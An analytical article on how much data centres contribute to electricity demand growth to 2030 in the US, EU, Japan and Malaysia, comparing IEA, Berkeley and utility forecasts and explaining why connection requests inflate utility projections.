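US data centres' electricity use will probably grow by somewhat more than the 210 TWh the IEA expects, given its pace in 2025, but by much less than in the Berkeley Reference Case. That case implies growth of about 410 TWh between 2025 and 2030. With that much growth, and other uses growing as the IEA expects, data centres would account for about 65% of US demand growth and 12% of world growth (both calculated).

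### Why utility forecasts are higher

Forecasts from utilities and grid planners are higher still. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) compiles them in an annual assessment. The figures that Smith and colleagues take from it imply US electricity use of about 5,500 TWh in 2030, compared with 4,657 TWh in the IEA's forecast. Both forecasts start from nearly the same level in 2024, so different definitions explain little of the gap.

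Smith and colleagues compared their data-centre estimate with NERC's total. By that comparison, data centres would account for 33% of growth between 2024 and 2030, and other uses would add 926 TWh, a rise of 24%. The 926 TWh is more than four times what the IEA expects from other uses between 2025 and 2030. Such a large increase is hard to believe after years of slow growth. More likely, utilities have included many more data centres than the Berkeley study's server numbers support.

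Utilities learn about future data centres mainly from connection requests, which can exaggerate demand. Some developers may ask several utilities for power and build only where they can connect first. Others apply before they have land, financing or a customer, because a place in the queue is valuable in itself. The IEA found that only around 20% of data-centre requests to US utilities go ahead in the short to medium term.

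Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and asks three utilities for a connection. If each utility includes the full request in its forecast, the national total includes 1,500 MW, which would use 13 TWh a year at full power. But only one site opens, and it uses half its connection capacity on average, or 2.2 TWh a year. The combined forecast is six times too high, even though each utility recorded a genuine request.

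The 50% in this example is Smith and colleagues' estimate of the share of connection capacity that data centres use. They note that good data are scarce, and EPRI found higher rates of 57–75%. Operators request more capacity than they need because they want spare equipment and room for maintenance. At 50%, the 649 TWh in the Berkeley study would require 148 GW of connections. A planner who assumed that the same connections were always fully used would estimate consumption at about 1,300 TWh.

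Planners can correct for this by counting only projects with signed contracts or by weighting each request by its chance of completion. But utilities have reasons to plan for high demand, since too little capacity can cause power cuts and regulators usually allow them to earn a return on what they build. High forecasts are useful for checking whether a local grid could cope, but adding them up gives a poor estimate of national consumption.

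Faster connections could turn more requests into real demand. In October 2025, the US energy secretary told the federal energy regulator to start work on rules for connecting large loads more quickly (p. 155). One proposal would let a developer apply for a data centre and its power station together, which would shorten the review and reduce the cost of grid upgrades.

### The European Union

The EU's electricity demand grows by about 300 TWh by 2030, mostly from transport and ordinary buildings. The IEA gives approximate figures for transport and industry. The table's figure for buildings is the remainder, and all the shares are calculated from the exact increase of 295 TWh.

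| Part of EU demand | Growth 2025–2030 | Share of EU growth |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and other uses | up to about 145 TWh | up to 49% |
| – of which data centres | up to about 45 TWh | up to 15% |
| Transport | over 100 TWh | over 34% |
| Industry | about 50 TWh | 17% |

The data-centre figure comes from the IEA's 2025 report, which projects growth of just over 45 TWh between 2024 and 2030 for all of Europe. The EU's growth from 2025 should be lower, because this figure includes non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Norway, and covers one more year. A newer projection might be higher, but it would have to be more than twice as high to match the growth from transport.

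Within buildings, the IEA expects cooling, heat pumps and ordinary commercial growth to add more to electricity demand than data centres do. Heat pump sales rose by an average of 9% in 13 European countries in the first half of 2025, though they stayed below their 2022 record (p. 172). Since the start of 2025, EU rules have required governments to stop subsidising new boilers that run only on fossil fuels.

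Growth in electricity demand from transport is well under way. Fully electric models made up just over 17% of new cars in the EU in 2025, up from less than 14% in 2024. The EU now lets carmakers meet its carbon dioxide limits on average over 2025–2027 instead of every year. This could delay some electric car sales, but the limits still apply.

### Will European industry recover?

The 50 TWh from industry is the least certain part of the EU forecast. Industrial electricity use fell by about 6% in each of 2022 and 2023, rose by close to 2% in 2024 and was roughly flat in 2025. These changes imply that use in 2025 was about 10% below its 2021 level and would have to grow by 11% to return to that level.

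The IEA assumes only a partial recovery in the EU's industrial electricity demand. If industry uses about a third of the EU's electricity, or roughly 850 TWh, growth of 50 TWh over five years is about 6%. Industry would regain a little over half of the demand it has lost since 2021.

This modest recovery had barely begun when the IEA made its forecast. In 2025, the main survey of euro area manufacturers pointed to growth only in August, after more than three years of contraction. Car production was around 10% lower than in 2019, and output fell in the energy-intensive chemical industry. Iron, steel and aluminium production was stable. Pharmaceutical companies grew strongly, but they use much less electricity for the value they produce.

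The gas shock of 2026 makes an industrial recovery harder. It pushed European gas prices to their highest levels since the 2022–2023 crisis, which had caused the earlier falls in industrial production. The IEA still expected EU electricity demand to grow by 2% in 2026, which it attributed to electrification, a cold start to the year and cooling during heatwaves. Total demand can therefore meet the forecast for a year or two even if industrial production does not recover.

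The European Commission launched the Clean Industrial Deal in 2025 to support industry. It is meant to raise more than €100 billion for clean manufacturing in the EU. Factories could also use more electricity without producing more if they replaced gas boilers and furnaces with electric ones. But companies have less reason to switch when electricity is expensive, and chemical plants that have closed permanently won't add to demand even if prices fall.

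If industrial demand stayed flat until 2030, total EU demand would grow by 245 TWh, or 1.9% a year instead of 2.3%. Data centres' share of the growth would rise from at most 15% to at most 18%. If industrial demand fell by another 50 TWh, their share could reach 23%. All these figures are calculations that assume data centres add the same amount of demand in each case. Flat industrial demand seems more likely than the forecast for the next year or two, but the forecast for 2030 is still possible if gas prices fall.

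### Japan

Data centres will account for more than half of Japan's electricity demand growth to 2030, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, an overview of the agency's research. This share is hard to reconcile with *Electricity 2026*, in which Japan's total demand grows by an average of about 1.2% a year.

Japan uses just under 950 TWh a year, so growth at that rate would add about 57 TWh by 2030. The IEA's 2025 report projects that Japanese data centres will use around 15 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, a rise of 80%. That is about a quarter of the 57 TWh. Data centres would account for more than half of the growth only if total demand rose by less than 30 TWh, or about 0.6% a year.

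The higher share probably comes from the 2025 report, when the IEA may have expected slower growth in Japan's electricity demand. The IEA could also have raised its projection for Japanese data centres since then, but they would have to add about twice as much demand to account for half of the growth in the February forecast. A quarter is the safer figure for comparisons with *Electricity 2026*.

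Japan's household demand falls by 0.6% a year and its business demand grows by 1.8%, so total growth of 1.2% implies that households account for about a quarter of consumption. At these rates, households would use about 7 TWh less in 2030 and businesses about 65 TWh more (all calculated).

When demand falls in one sector, each growing sector accounts for a larger share of the net increase in total demand. In Japan, data centres make up 23% of the 65 TWh increase in business use but 26% of the net increase in total demand. If other uses fell by as much as data centres grew, total demand would not change and data centres' share of its growth would be meaningless.

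Other businesses, particularly new semiconductor factories, also contribute to the growth in Japan's electricity demand. Demand had fallen over the past decade but rose by around 1.6% in 2025, partly because of the weather. The IEA expects growth of around 1% in 2026, rising to 1.5% by 2030.

### Malaysia

The IEA expects data centres to account for as much as a fifth of Malaysia's electricity demand growth to 2030, compared with 4–6% in emerging economies as a whole.

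Malaysia's data centres would add little electricity demand in absolute terms. The country contributes 8% of Southeast Asia's demand growth (p. 143), or about 34 TWh, so its data centres would add up to about 7 TWh. That is less than half of the increase in Japan and about 3% of the increase in the United States (all calculated).

The share is high because data centres cluster in southern Malaysia, which forms a regional hub with Singapore. The state utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad, has announced a $10 billion investment in its grid to support the data centres. But households, factories and petrochemical plants also use more electricity each year. Total demand grows by 3.2% a year in the forecast, close to its average since 2018.

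Malaysian electricity demand grew more slowly in 2025, by 1.3%, or about 2.5 TWh. If data centres had added 1.4 TWh that year, the highest annual average the forecast implies, they would have accounted for more than half of the increase. In a single slow year, Malaysia's demand growth can look as dependent on data centres as that of the United States.

### How slow growth in other uses raises the share

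To separate the effect of data centres from that of slow growth in other uses, suppose that those uses grew by 18% in each economy over the five years, as they do worldwide. The last column of the table shows the share data centres would then have if their own growth stayed the same. All the figures are calculated except the world increase for data centres.

| Economy | Growth in data centres' use | Growth in other uses | Data centres' share of growth | Share if other uses grew by 18% |
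|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 210 TWh | 5% | 49% | 23% |
| European Union | up to 45 TWh | at least 10% | up to 15% | up to 9% |
| Japan | about 15 TWh | 5% | 26% | 8% |
| Malaysia | up to 7 TWh | 14% | up to 20% | up to 17% |
| World | 460 TWh | 18% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In Japan and the EU, data centres' forecast share is above the world average almost entirely because other uses are expected to grow slowly. Malaysia's share is high because the country is adding many data centres for the size of its power system, and slow growth in other uses makes little difference.

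Both effects matter in the United States, where the IEA forecasts that data centres will make up half of the increase in electricity demand. If other uses grew faster, data centres would still make up almost a quarter of the increase, nearly three times the world average share. Slow growth in demand from homes, factories and transport roughly doubles that share.
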